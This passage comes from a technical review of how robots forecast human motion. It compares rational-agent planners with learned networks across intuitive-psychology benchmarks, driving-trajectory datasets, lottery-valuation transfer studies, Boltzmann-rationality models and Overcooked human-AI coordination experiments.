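The network did slightly better with a whole scenario missing from its training data than with a single type missing, perhaps because the variety of the training data mattered more than how closely it resembled the test. In the scenario test, Shu and colleagues trained one network on three complete scenarios. In the single-type test, they trained a separate network for each scenario, using only the remaining types in it.

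The planner did worst on trials in which a smaller wall replaced the original one. Its accuracy was 0.85 with full training, 0.80 when training left out this type of trial, and 0.75 when training left out the scenario. The training trials had given the planner an inaccurate cost function, so it sometimes predicted that the agent would walk around a wall that the agent jumped over. The earlier videos of each agent partly corrected this error, and without them performance would have dropped by a further 10 to 15 percent.

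The test favored the planner. The simulated agents followed waypoints that the researchers had written by hand to be efficient. By design, an agent's preferences stayed the same throughout a trial, and only the situation could change. Both models received the exact position and size of every object, but only the planner had a physics engine and a search algorithm. This engine was not the one that generated the videos, and it approximated every obstacle as a box and everything else as a sphere, so its physics was only roughly right. The study gives good evidence that a planner transfers when the assumptions behind the argument are true, but almost none about how often they are true of people at a workbench.

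Shu and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate 3D reconstruction and a model of the physics will not always be available in real scenes. A learned model might eventually supply the physics. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) trains networks to predict what comes next in ordinary video, then uses their prediction error as a measure of surprise at physically impossible events. It hypothesizes that such a network captures how objects behave without representing them directly, but the planner in *AGENT* needs explicit representations of objects.

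### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

The test by Gandhi and colleagues uses flat shapes moving through a grid, seen from above. Models receive eight trials as input and then evaluate a ninth. The training tasks deliberately differ from the test tasks. For example, the models learn about preferences from agents right next to both objects and about navigation from scenes with one object, but the test requires both skills at once.

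The test also includes agents that have been taking pointless detours, and *AGENT* has nothing comparable. A model should rate a roundabout path as surprising if the agent has moved efficiently before, but not if the agent never has.

The three networks that Gandhi and colleagues report in detail scored 26 to 48 percent on preferences, below the 50 percent expected by chance. In about 70 percent of trials, the two recurrent networks predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of what it had chosen before. Later networks improved, but unevenly. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold) used a transformer that processes video. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) used a network that receives the objects and their spatial relations as a graph. The table gives accuracy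 in percent.

| Task | Video network (2021) | Video transformer | Graph network (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent prefers an object, not a place | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Preference belongs to one agent only | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Inefficient agents may stay inefficient | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| No barrier, so no need to fetch a key | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Barrier blocks the goal, so the agent needs the key | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 |

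No network did well on every task. The one that best learned preferences did worse than chance with inefficient agents, and the one that best handled inefficient agents was at chance on preferences.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a Bayesian inverse planner that came close to a perfect score on most tasks. The planner learns each agent's efficiency and preferences from a few examples, so it does not have to assume that every agent moves efficiently. Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare their network with it, arguing that the planner makes strong assumptions and that its plausibility scores come from classifiers trained on synthetic data similar to the test set. Their objection is reasonable and makes the size of the planner's lead uncertain.

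A surprise score for a whole scene can also be misleading. According to *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), a paper on models that predict video, such a score may reflect differences unrelated to the violation. This problem could affect the 2021 video network, which predicts entire frames, more than a model that predicts only the agent's path.

### Large models

Scores for the large models of 2025 and 2026 on either benchmark are hard to find. The closest test, *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024), includes some images in the style of *AGENT* among 100 questions about people's intentions. All 37 models scored above chance, and the best, including GPT-4o, came close to human accuracy. But each question shows a single image, so a model can't observe an agent in one layout and predict its behavior in another. Gao and colleagues suggest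 that the models may succeed by associating features of a scene with typical actions, and that similar pictures may have been common in the training data.

*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) tested large models on recordings from wearable cameras. The models were close to human accuracy at inferring the wearer's goal, but fell short at inferring the wearer's beliefs and next actions. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a separate benchmark with 3,477 wearable-camera recordings from 348 people. The best model picked the right goal from a list 84 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for people. When models had to state the goal themselves, only 55 percent of their answers were relevant.

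Newer models may well score higher. Neither benchmark shows whether a large model transfers to new layouts, since the recordings show everyday life, which is common in the training data. The gap between goal and next-action scores in *EgoToM* suggests that a model can identify what someone wants without being able to work out, as a planner does, what they will do about it.

### Valuing lotteries across groups of people

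*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) separates the two kinds of shift more cleanly than any of these tests, and its data come from real people. It draws on data from 44 groups of participants (subject pools) in 14 earlier papers. Participants had stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as a given lottery with two possible prizes. The task was to predict this amount from the prizes and their probabilities.

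Andrews and colleagues compared two economic models with two flexible algorithms. Expected utility theory assumes people weight the value of each prize by its true probability. Cumulative prospect theory allows for people distorting these probabilities. The algorithms were kernel regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Neither algorithm contains a theory of how people value lotteries.

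When the training and test data came from the same pool, both flexible algorithms beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools, but the margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

Andrews and colleagues then trained each method on one pool and tested it on another. Since some pools are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the test pool itself. A normalized error of 1 means that the method predicted as well as the best method fitted to that pool. At the 5th percentile, the normalized error was 1.02 for both prospect theory and the random forest, but at the 95th percentile it was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest.

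Data from one of the 14 papers allowed a test of whether flexible algorithms learn the quirks of a particular group of people. Participants in 29 countries had valued the same 27 lotteries, and participants in a 30th country had valued 23 of them. If the algorithms learned such quirks, they should also transfer badly between these 30 groups. The ranges of raw transfer error were indistinguishable between the methods. On the normalized measure, some difference remained, but it was smaller than before.

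The 30 pools differ almost entirely in p(y | x), because people in different countries value the same lottery differently. No method can learn these differences from another country's data, so all of them lose about the same amount of accuracy. Across all 44 pools, p(x) changes as well, and the economic models are better at predicting the value of lotteries unlike any in the training data.

An example based on one in the paper shows how this works. Suppose the only training observation is that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree can fit this by predicting $3 for every lottery. A simple expected utility model says that z dollars are worth zᵃ to a person, and it finds the exponent a from

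0.5 × 10ᵃ = 3ᵃ

which gives a ≈ 0.58. If people in another pool value the same lottery at $4, both methods are off by $1. Now take a new lottery that pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, and suppose people value it at $11. The tree still predicts $3. The economic model predicts

(0.1 × 20⁰·⁵⁸ + 0.9 × 10⁰·⁵⁸)^(1/0.58)

or just under $11. Its formula connects the two lotteries, so a single observation of one is informative about the other.

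Andrews and colleagues also tried to predict the ratio of the forest's error to that of prospect theory, using facts about the training and test lotteries but not how people had valued them. Their predictions had about 70 percent less squared error than always guessing the same ratio. In three pools, every lottery had the same pair of prizes and only the probabilities varied. After training on one of these, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times after training on any other pool. Similarly, a network trained at a bench where the cup and the tool never move has no data on how behavior changes when they do.

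The study is limited as evidence about robots because valuing a lottery takes one step and involves no movement or planning, and because the flexible algorithms were simpler than a modern forecaster. Each algorithm was also trained on a single pool, which gave it little variety to learn from. With three training pools, the economic models still transferred better, but by a smaller margin.

Prospect theory is also not a model of a perfectly rational person. Leaving out one of its parameters, it replaces the probability p of the larger prize with the weight

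w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With γ = 0.5, a 10 percent chance gets a weight of 0.25, so the model predicts that people will overvalue long shots. The model transfers well because it applies the same distortion to every lottery, including those nobody in the training pool has valued. The transfer argument therefore requires a rule that connects people's behavior in one situation to their behavior in another. The rule can include their mistakes, so people need not choose optimally. If someone at the bench always reaches with the right hand, even for objects nearer the left, a planner can include that habit as a cost and carry it over to a new layout.

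## Whether more and broader data closes the gap

A rational-agent model can carry behavior over to a new layout because its builders supplied a rule that connects one layout to another. A network might learn such a rule if its recordings covered enough layouts. The network that failed on new roundabout exits in 2021 had trained on only 1,948 examples, all from one exit, so its failure is weak evidence about a network trained on thousands of exits. In the lottery study, too, the flexible algorithms trailed by less when they trained on three groups of people instead of one.

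More data helps close this gap only if it is also more varied. Suppose we have 1,000 recorded reaches at the bench, all with the cup on the left. Another 100,000 like them would improve the forecast of how the hand speeds up and slows down, but would not show whether the hand is heading for the cup or just to the left. A hundred reaches with the cup in different places would show which it is.

### Scaling on familiar roads

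The strongest case for scale is the Waymo study by Baniodeh and colleagues, with its 447,000 hours of driving. They trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven computing budgets. For each budget C, they estimated the lowest loss that any size of network could reach on validation data. These losses fit the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

where b is negative. The first term is a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation shrinks it by the same factor. The constant L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. It may reflect how unpredictable people really are, but Baniodeh and colleagues mainly suspect the limited dataset, the overlap between training examples and the simple description of each scene.

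They also measured how best to divide additional computation between a larger network and more training data. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is the training computation. With ten times the computation, the network should be about 4.3 times as large and train on about 2.8 times as many examples. The study's statement that model size grows about 1.5 times as fast as data refers to the ratio of these exponents. The networks still have only about one fiftieth as many parameters as a language model trained with the same computation. One suggested reason is that most driving is uneventful, so a network needs a lot of driving data to learn the rarer maneuvers.

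The team also fine-tuned the networks to steer a car along a route in 30-second simulations. A run failed if the car collided or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. As computation increased, the number of failures fell along a similar curve.

The training data include city streets in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, freeways and construction zones, but Baniodeh and colleagues report no test on a city or type of behavior left out of training. In their closest test, they trained networks only on other road users and then tested them on Waymo's own car, which a person was driving. The networks predicted it reasonably well, and ten miles of data on other road users were as useful as two to three miles of data on the car itself. But all the data came from the same vehicles on the same roads, so the scaling law describes how forecasts improve on roads like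 those already recorded. That may be enough for a company that can record every city it serves, but it doesn't measure how large the error would be in a city without recordings.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

*Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) tested forecasters on data from a different source than their training data. It used two public driving datasets, Argoverse 2 (about 200,000 usable training scenes) and Waymo Open Motion (about 472,000). Both were converted to the same format, with five seconds of history and 4.1 seconds to predict.

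They compared two established networks, QCNet and Forecast-MAE, with their own much smaller one, EP. The first two represent a path as a list of points, while EP uses polynomials, smooth curves described by a few coefficients. At ten points per second, a list of points for a 4.1-second path in two dimensions takes 82 numbers. A cubic curve, for example, takes only eight and cannot jitter from one point to the next.

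The next table gives results after training on Waymo. The error is the distance between the predicted and true final positions, for the best of six predictions. One version of EP follows QCNet in weighting all road users equally during training, while the other follows Forecast-MAE in giving less weight to those other than the main one in each scene.

| Network | Parameters | Error on Waymo | Error on Argoverse 2 | Increase |
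|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 7.6 million | 0.70 m | 1.21 m | 74% |
| Forecast-MAE | 1.9 million | 0.83 m | 1.37 m | 65% |
| EP, trained like QCNet | 0.35 million | 0.80 m | 1.20 m | 49% |
| EP, trained like Forecast-MAE | 0.35 million | 0.83 m | 1.33 m | 62% |

On unfamiliar data, the first version of EP matched QCNet, a network 22 times its size. Its average error over the whole path was clearly lower (0.61 meters compared with 0.70). The comparison is a little unfair to QCNet, which ran out of memory on Waymo's complex maps and had to be limited to the nearest 50 road users and 80 map elements.

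Training on Waymo, the larger dataset, seemed to worsen generalization, though they had expected it to help. The error of the single best guess from this version of EP fell by 2 percent when the model was trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo, but rose by 78 percent when the datasets were swapped. QCNet also generalized worse after training on Waymo, and Forecast-MAE did no better than before.

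Yao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that they accidentally made the Waymo task too easy. Waymo's creators selected scenes in which something interesting happens after the first 1.1 seconds, so when a model receives five seconds of history, much of the interesting movement is already in its input, and the remaining movement is closer to constant speed. The second is that Waymo's positions are less noisy than Argoverse 2's, and smooth curves may help a network trained on noisy data and applied to clean data more than one trained on clean data and applied to noisy data. No controlled experiment has separated the two explanations.

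The absolute errors make the result less surprising. On Argoverse 2, EP's single best guess was off by 1.46 meters after training on Waymo and by 1.16 meters after training on Argoverse 2 itself, a difference of 26 percent. On Waymo, it was off by 1.14 meters after training on Argoverse 2 and by 0.82 meters after training on Waymo, a difference of 39 percent. By this comparison, EP transferred better from the larger dataset, Waymo, and much of the 78 percent rise comes from Argoverse 2 being harder to predict. Even so, EP predicted Argoverse 2 less accurately after training on Waymo, with twice as many scenes, than after training on Argoverse 2.

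EP does not model goals or use a planner. It benefited from a restriction on the shape of paths, which holds for cars in any city and would hold for hands at any bench. The study is therefore evidence for built-in structure in general, but it did not test goals and costs, which are another kind of structure.

### Failures that have little to do with behavior

Forecasters sometimes fail on a new dataset because of how the data was recorded. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) trained a forecaster on American highways and tested it on a Chinese expressway. The average error was 4.12 meters over one second and 10.78 meters over three. Fine-tuning the forecaster on drone recordings from another site in the same Chinese dataset, which had 1,041 vehicles in all, reduced the errors on the original test site to 0.87 and 2.52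 meters.

Differences in driving culture, such as merging habits, can't explain all of the error. The original forecasts were off by 7.08 meters after one second, but even a driver who brakes at 8 meters per second squared, about as hard as a car can, ends up only 4 meters behind where constant speed would have taken them in that time. Part of the error probably comes from differences in measurement or format, which the fine-tuning also corrected.

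*OmniTraj* (Gao, Luan and colleagues, 2025) identified one such difference, the frame rate. A hand that moves 2 centimeters between two video frames is moving at 20 centimeters per second if the video runs at ten frames per second, but at only 5 centimeters per second if it runs at 2.5 frames per second. A network trained only at ten frames per second, with no input for the frame rate, will predict that the slower hand travels four times as far as it does.

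Their network receives the frame rate as an input. They trained it on ten datasets, including street traffic, basketball and recordings of body poses, and tested it without further training on two pedestrian datasets with different timing. Its average displacement error was 1.01 on one and 0.93 on the other, compared with 3.40 and 3.58 for an earlier pretrained network. A version trained only on positions, without poses or the outlines of people and vehicles, scored 1.57 and 1.91, so the broader training data helped even though the test supplied only positions. But in a separate experiment on timing alone, supplying the frame rate was an effective fix by itself. A planner does not have this timing problem if its builder writes speeds and costs in physical units.

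Very general pretraining has been less successful so far. *Schrödinger's Cat* (2026) describes a model, trained on varied data, that predicts how anything in a scene might move. Without task-specific training, it was only about as accurate on the standard pedestrian recordings as *Social LSTM* from 2016. But it can predict the motion of things other than pedestrians, which specialized forecasters cannot.

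Newer driving networks transfer better when the datasets are closely related. *MoCAR* (2026) compared four forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on the older Argoverse 1, both recorded in American cities. Its own forecaster had 20 to 42 percent lower error than the next best on the three measures, and ten more rounds of training on the older dataset improved it substantially.

More detailed descriptions of the road do not seem to help by themselves. Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Features*, recorded driving in Stuttgart, Germany, and Sunnyvale, California, and trained QCNet with and without speed limits, stop lines and more detail about each vehicle. The minADE over six predictions was 0.47 meters in every version. They conclude that the network either infers this information already or cannot use it. Because they tested these versions only on their own dataset,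 speed limits might still help in a new country. A planner can penalize speeding on any road with a known limit, whereas a network has to learn from its data how the limit affects speed. When they tested networks across datasets, each did best on the dataset it had trained on.

### Predicting which data will transfer

If the source of the data matters, engineers need a way to choose it. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a separate forecaster on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, giving 552 pairs. They looked for a score that would predict the error without training a forecaster for every pair.

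To compute the score, they trained another network on all the datasets to compress each scene into 32 numbers. They summarized each dataset as a bell-shaped distribution over these numbers, and measured how badly the training dataset's distribution covers that of the test dataset. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single number with the same mean in both datasets, it is

D(test ‖ train) = ln(σ_train / σ_test) + σ_test² / (2σ_train²) − ½

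where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the number is where reaches end, from left to right. At a varied bench the standard deviation is 30 centimeters, and at a bench where the cup never moves it is 5. Training at the varied bench and testing at the fixed one gives a divergence of 1.3, but the opposite direction gives 15.7. The real datasets have similar asymmetries. The divergence is 358 for a network that moves from Waymo to the smaller nuScenes dataset, and 36,602 for one that moves from nuScenes to Waymo.

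Across all pairs, the divergence had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the forecaster's error, compared with 0.62 for the difference in average speed alone. Westny and colleagues also used the divergence to pick one training dataset for each test dataset, and compared the result with the best possible pick.

| How to pick the training dataset | Pick was among the three best | Average extra error |
|---|---|---|
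| Lowest divergence | 83% | 21% |
| Closest average speed | 38% | 70% |
| Largest dataset | 21% | 243% |
| At random | 13% | 667% |

Picking the largest dataset nearly always means picking Waymo. Waymo transfers well to many other datasets, but the rule still does poorly on average, probably because a few bad matches dominate that average. City data, for example, transferred badly to highways, where errors are normally very small.

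The experiment did not combine datasets, so it does not show that a varied mixture would do worse than one well-chosen source. Computing the score also requires some recordings from the new setting, so it can help an engineer choose training data for a bench that someone has already filmed, but not anticipate problems in a situation nobody has recorded.

Pedestrian datasets were far from most driving data by this measure, but models trained on several driving datasets still had surprisingly low errors on pedestrians. Westny and colleagues advise caution about these low errors, because pedestrians move slowly and the best of six predictions will usually land near them anyway.

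### Simple rules on an unseen dataset

If structure matters more than the amount of data, a very simple predictor might transfer better than a network. In *TRAJEVO*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short prediction programs, starting from one that assumes constant velocity. The language model combined and modified the better programs over several generations, using their errors in predicting recorded pedestrians' paths as feedback. One search took about five minutes and cost about five cents. The finished program runs without the language model.

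The team developed and tested the programs on the pedestrian recordings used in *Social LSTM*, then tested them on the unfamiliar Stanford Drone Dataset, where distances are in pixels. The table gives the minADE over 20 predictions.

| Predictor | Familiar benchmark | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved rules | 0.35 m | 12.59 pixels |
| EigenTrajectory (network) | 0.21 m | 14.55 pixels |
| Constant velocity | 0.52 m | 18.82 pixels |

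On the familiar benchmark, the best network, MoFlow, had an error of 0.20 meters, and the rules' error was 75 percent higher. On the unseen dataset, the rules' error was about 13 percent lower than EigenTrajectory's, although Zhao and colleagues describe the improvement as over 20 percent. At the final position, the rules' error was only 7 percent lower. MoFlow transferred worse, and in one of the five training setups its error was 17.27 pixels, compared with 16.28 for constant velocity with some random variation.

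The published program for one location uses simple rules to make 20 predictions. Fourteen continue the recent average velocity with small random changes, three turn more sharply, two steer away from nearby people, and one slows down. The program has no goals, map or obstacles. At the bench, it would predict that the hand continues roughly as it is moving, and it could not be used to tell whether the person wants the cup or the tool.

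The scoring method also suits this design. The instructions to the language model called for at least one good path out of 20 and encouraged some variety, so a program can do well by spreading its guesses, like the fanned forecaster in the earlier bench example. The networks were scored the same way, so the comparison is fair by that measure, but it does not show that the rules assign better probabilities.

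These cross-dataset studies show that networks still lose accuracy when the data change and that simple restrictions can reduce the loss. None of the studies included a planner with goals, so they cannot show how a current network would compare with a rational-agent model in the same new setting.

### Few recordings of people with robots

Wang and colleagues note that good motion data are scarce compared with text and images, and the shortage is worse for people who work beside robots. *PrediFlow* (2025) forecasts a person's movements while the person and a robot take a product apart. Its developers trained it only on their own recordings because there is no large dataset of such work in manufacturing. Unlike a company with millions of hours of driving data, a factory with a few hours of recordings can't hope that its data already cover most situations.

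Videos of people using their hands could supply some of what is missing. *Motus2* (2026), a model for robot hands, learned to predict human wrist and hand movements from up to 20,000 hours of first-person video. With D hours of video, its error on held-out recordings was approximately

0.101 − 0.005 ln D

This gives an error of about 0.063 for 2,000 hours of video and 0.051 for 20,000, a reduction of about 18 percent for ten times as much video. The test recordings were new, but the paper does not describe them as coming from new places or tasks. As with Waymo, the curve measures improvement on familiar kinds of data.

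*MotionForesight* (2026) does include new places in its tests. It adapts a video model to predict how points in a scene will move in three dimensions when people handle objects. It trains the model on 40,000 videos, then tests it on new clips from the same collection and on 50 phone videos from homes and offices, with new objects and viewpoints. Comparing two such tests helps show how much a forecaster depends on familiar scenes, which new clips from the training collection cannot show alone.

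The cross-dataset results suggest that, for the workbench, more varied recordings would help more than a larger number of similar ones. Someone with a week to record could move the cup and the tool between reaches, change the task and bring in different people. Hand videos from elsewhere could teach a network how people reach and grasp, but it would still need recordings of people responding to a moving arm.

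## When people depart from the assumed rationality

A rational-agent model needs few recordings because it relies mostly on its assumptions about behavior, so it fails where people's real behavior doesn't match them. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification. The Boltzmann rule allows for random, independent slips, but real departures from rationality usually have a cause, so they tend to recur and to go in a particular direction. The table lists five kinds of departure, each with a movement that a simple Boltzmann model can explain only as noise.

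| Departure | Situation at the bench | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | The person wants a notepad that is not on the list of goals | The hand goes straight ahead, between the cup and the tool |
| Missing feature of the reward | The person avoids a hot lamp that the cost function leaves out | The hand makes a detour around what looks like free space |
| False belief | Someone moved the tool while the person was away | The hand goes to the tool's old place |
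| Limited planning | The tool's cord is caught under the box | The hand reaches the tool, then turns back to lift the box |
| Consistent habit | The person always passes the box on the left, although the right is shorter | The hand takes the longer way every time |

A model that represents beliefs can explain why a person reaches for an object where it used to be, and a planner that looks only a limited number of steps ahead can explain why a person doesn't foresee that a cord will catch. Goals and features missing from the model are harder to handle because the builder usually doesn't know they are missing. Habits require a model that links a person's current actions to their past ones.

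### A goal that is not on the list

Suppose the notepad lies six squares straight ahead of the hand, but the model lists only the cup and the tool as goals. The hand moves forward five times. With β at 1, each step has a probability of 0.24 under either goal, so the cup and the tool stay at 0.5 each. From these probabilities alone, the person appears undecided.

The probability of the whole path is more informative. Five steps at 0.24 give about 0.0009, or 1 in 1,100, whereas the path of someone heading straight for the cup would have a probability of 0.13. Choosing among the three moves at random would produce five forward moves with a probability of 0.004, almost five times the model's figure, so the model fits this reach worse than chance does. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this poor fit because it gives only the relative probabilities of the listed goals, which always add up to 1.

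If the builder had listed the notepad as a possible goal and counted forward distance for it, someone who wanted the notepad would take each forward step with probability 0.79. Even with a prior of 0.01, the probability that the person wanted the notepad would reach 0.78 after five forward steps.

### Treating β as a measure of confidence

A robot can at least detect that its model fits badly. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, reinterpreted β for this purpose. In their account, a low β need not mean that the person is irrational. It means that the robot's model currently explains the person's movement poorly. The robot keeps a probability for each of several values of β and updates them after every movement:

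P(β | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(β | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) π(aₜ | sₜ, β)

At the bench, we might start with equal probabilities for β = 0, 1 and 3. After the five forward steps, the probabilities are 0.82, 0.18 and nearly zero. The forecast for the next step is then 0.34 left, 0.32 forward and 0.34 right. This forecast is sensible for avoiding a collision, because the robot keeps its arm clear of a wider area. But it still doesn't predict that the hand will continue forward. If the notepad were on the list, the probability of a forward step would be 0.67.

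Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Between observations, their method moves the probabilities slightly back toward equality, so that older evidence counts for less and confidence can recover. It can also estimate β and the goal together. A planner then rejects any path on which the estimated chance of a collision at some moment exceeds 1 percent.

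One test replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people in a simulation where a small quadcopter had to cross the same room. It compared the adaptive β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the adaptive version usually kept a greater distance than either fixed version and also arrived sooner. When people walked to an unlisted goal, the distances were similar but the adaptive version was several seconds faster. The replayed walkers could not react to the quadcopter, so the test does not cover people who make way for a robot or deliberately block it.

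### Longer lists and changing goals

Newer work estimates the goal as well as the confidence. In *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, Yin, Lu and Mou (2025) spread 45 candidate goals along the edges and through the middle of a map, so that at least one is likely to be near the true destination. Their model lets the goal change at any step, as one of Baker and colleagues' models did. For each goal, it also estimates a separate number that plays the role of β.

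They ran 500 simulations in which a target kept switching goals, and turned the two additions on and off. The last column gives the share of forecasts whose most probable map cell was correct.

| Version | Probability given to the true goal | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, fixed β | 0.17 | 33% |
| Fixed goal, estimated β | 0.16 | 34% |
| Changing goal, fixed β | 0.31 | 55% |
| Changing goal, estimated β | 0.34 | 61% |

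Estimating β helped find the goal only when the model also allowed the goal to change. Otherwise, the model treats a turn toward a new destination as random movement and adjusts its estimate of β to fit. The simulated targets followed the model's own movement formula and chose only listed goals, so these results provide little evidence about destinations far from every candidate. However, a long list of candidates is practical on a flat map. With 150 candidates and a finer grid, each update took less than 5 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

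Yin and colleagues also tested the method on the pedestrian recordings that *Social LSTM* used. Its average error was 0.34 to 0.46 meters across the five scenes. Three recent networks had errors of 0.54 to 1.47 meters when all 20 of their forecasts counted, but the best of these networks had errors of only 0.13 to 0.35 meters by the usual score, which counts only the best of the 20. The first comparison probably favors the Bayesian method. Yin and colleagues recommend using the mean of its samples in simple scenes, and averaging lowers the distance error, whereas the networks' samples were scored separately. The method also used each walker's full history, not just the usual 3.2 seconds.

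At the bench, a builder could treat every square of the surface as a possible goal. The robot could then predict which square the hand is moving toward without having a name for what is there. With that prediction, the robot could stay out of the way but could not hand over the notepad.

### Overcooked and the cost of expecting a perfect partner

Much of the evidence on departures from rationality comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

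Agents are commonly trained for games through self-play, in which an agent practices with copies of itself. This amounts to assuming a partner who plays almost perfectly and in the same style as the agent. Self-play works well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help. In one of Carroll and colleagues' small examples, an agent expects 3 points, the opponent errs, and the agent gets 7. When two players share the score, a mistake hurts both. An agent that counts on its partner to make the best move may choose an option worth 8 points and get only 1.

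The alternative was to practice with a model of real players. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people in five kitchens, about 16 games in each, and trained small networks by behavior cloning. For each kitchen, one network served as the practice partner, and another, trained on separate games, stood in for a person during testing.

Agents trained through self-play scored very well with themselves and much worse with the stand-in. Agents trained with the cloned partner did considerably better with the stand-in. A near-optimal planner had the same problem as self-play in the two kitchens where planning was feasible, largely because it planned for a partner who moves efficiently, and people are much slower. Planning for the cloned partner instead did not fix this, because small differences between the cloned partner and the stand-in left the planner stuck in loops. It did well only when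 it had the stand-in's exact policy.

Sixty people recruited online then each played with one kind of agent. The agents trained with cloned partners scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same in the other two, where the cloned models predicted people poorly. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' peculiarities.

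Those peculiarities were often rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents walked in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of two pots and waited there while the person filled the other. The agents trained with cloned partners adapted more. When carrying a plate, they took the shorter route, but when carrying onions, they often let the person choose the direction.

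A partner may also want something that the score leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, and a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent that had practiced with many different skilled partners ignored this preference and added onions to the tomato soups, which made them worthless. Practicing with partners of varied skill and style had not prepared it for one with a different aim. The paper therefore recommends adding practice partners with various preferences, including some that lower the score.

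### Boltzmann rationality at the level of chance

The self-play agents and the planner assumed near-perfect play, so their failure does not count against a model that allows for noise. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) tested such a model on recorded games between people in three of the kitchens. At each step, a predictor received the game so far and assigned probabilities to the player's next action. The Boltzmann-rational model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens, while a behavior-cloned network did far better.

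Part of this result comes from waiting, because most of the recorded actions were "stay" and a model of an efficient player probably gives pauses too little probability. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, the Boltzmann model did better, but still worse than the cloned network. They had also fixed β at 10, about the noisiest setting at which simulated players still scored points. With β at zero, the model would match random guessing, so a value fitted to the recordings could not have done worse than chance on them. But a very low β would have discarded most of the model's information about the game.

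These allowances do not explain people's consistency. One player made the same inefficient move every time a particular recorded state came up, but the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different move.

### From paths to policies

The trouble lies in what the usual model treats as random. It gives each path τ, with total reward R(τ), a probability

P(τ) ∝ exp(β R(τ))

Once the reward and the goal are settled, this formula makes the next action depend only on the current state, not on earlier actions. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter who takes a slightly longer route to work four days in a row. On the fifth day, the model still predicts the shortest route with high confidence.

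They instead apply the exponential to policies. A policy covers every state, so it describes a person's whole way of acting. If J(π) is the average total reward that someone who follows policy π would earn, then

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

This is the Boltzmann policy distribution. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person keeps the same policy throughout. Each action is therefore evidence about which policy the person has, and the forecast averages over the policies that remain plausible:

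P(aₜ | past) = Σ_π π(aₜ | sₜ) P(π | past)

Suppose someone repeatedly fetches things from behind the box, and going around the left takes one step more than going around the right. With β = 1, the model of paths gives the left a probability of 0.27 on every reach. We can limit the model of policies to two habits, going left nine times in ten or right nine times in ten. The left-hand habit takes 0.8 more steps per reach on average, so it starts with a probability of 0.31.

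| Reaches so far | Probability of left, model of paths | Probability of left, model of policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| One, around the left | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Two, both around the left | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Lowering β would not fix the model of paths, because it could raise the probability of left to at most 0.5, however often the person went left.

### Computing the distribution with a network

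Unlike the two habits, the policies for a whole kitchen are too numerous to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a latent-variable network, similar in design to the generative forecasters described earlier. The network takes the current state and z, a list of 1,000 random numbers, and outputs a probability for each action. It acts as one policy across all states while z is fixed, and as another when z changes. In a small grid where an agent carries apples around an obstacle, one number in z came to control the direction on the way out and another the direction on the way back.

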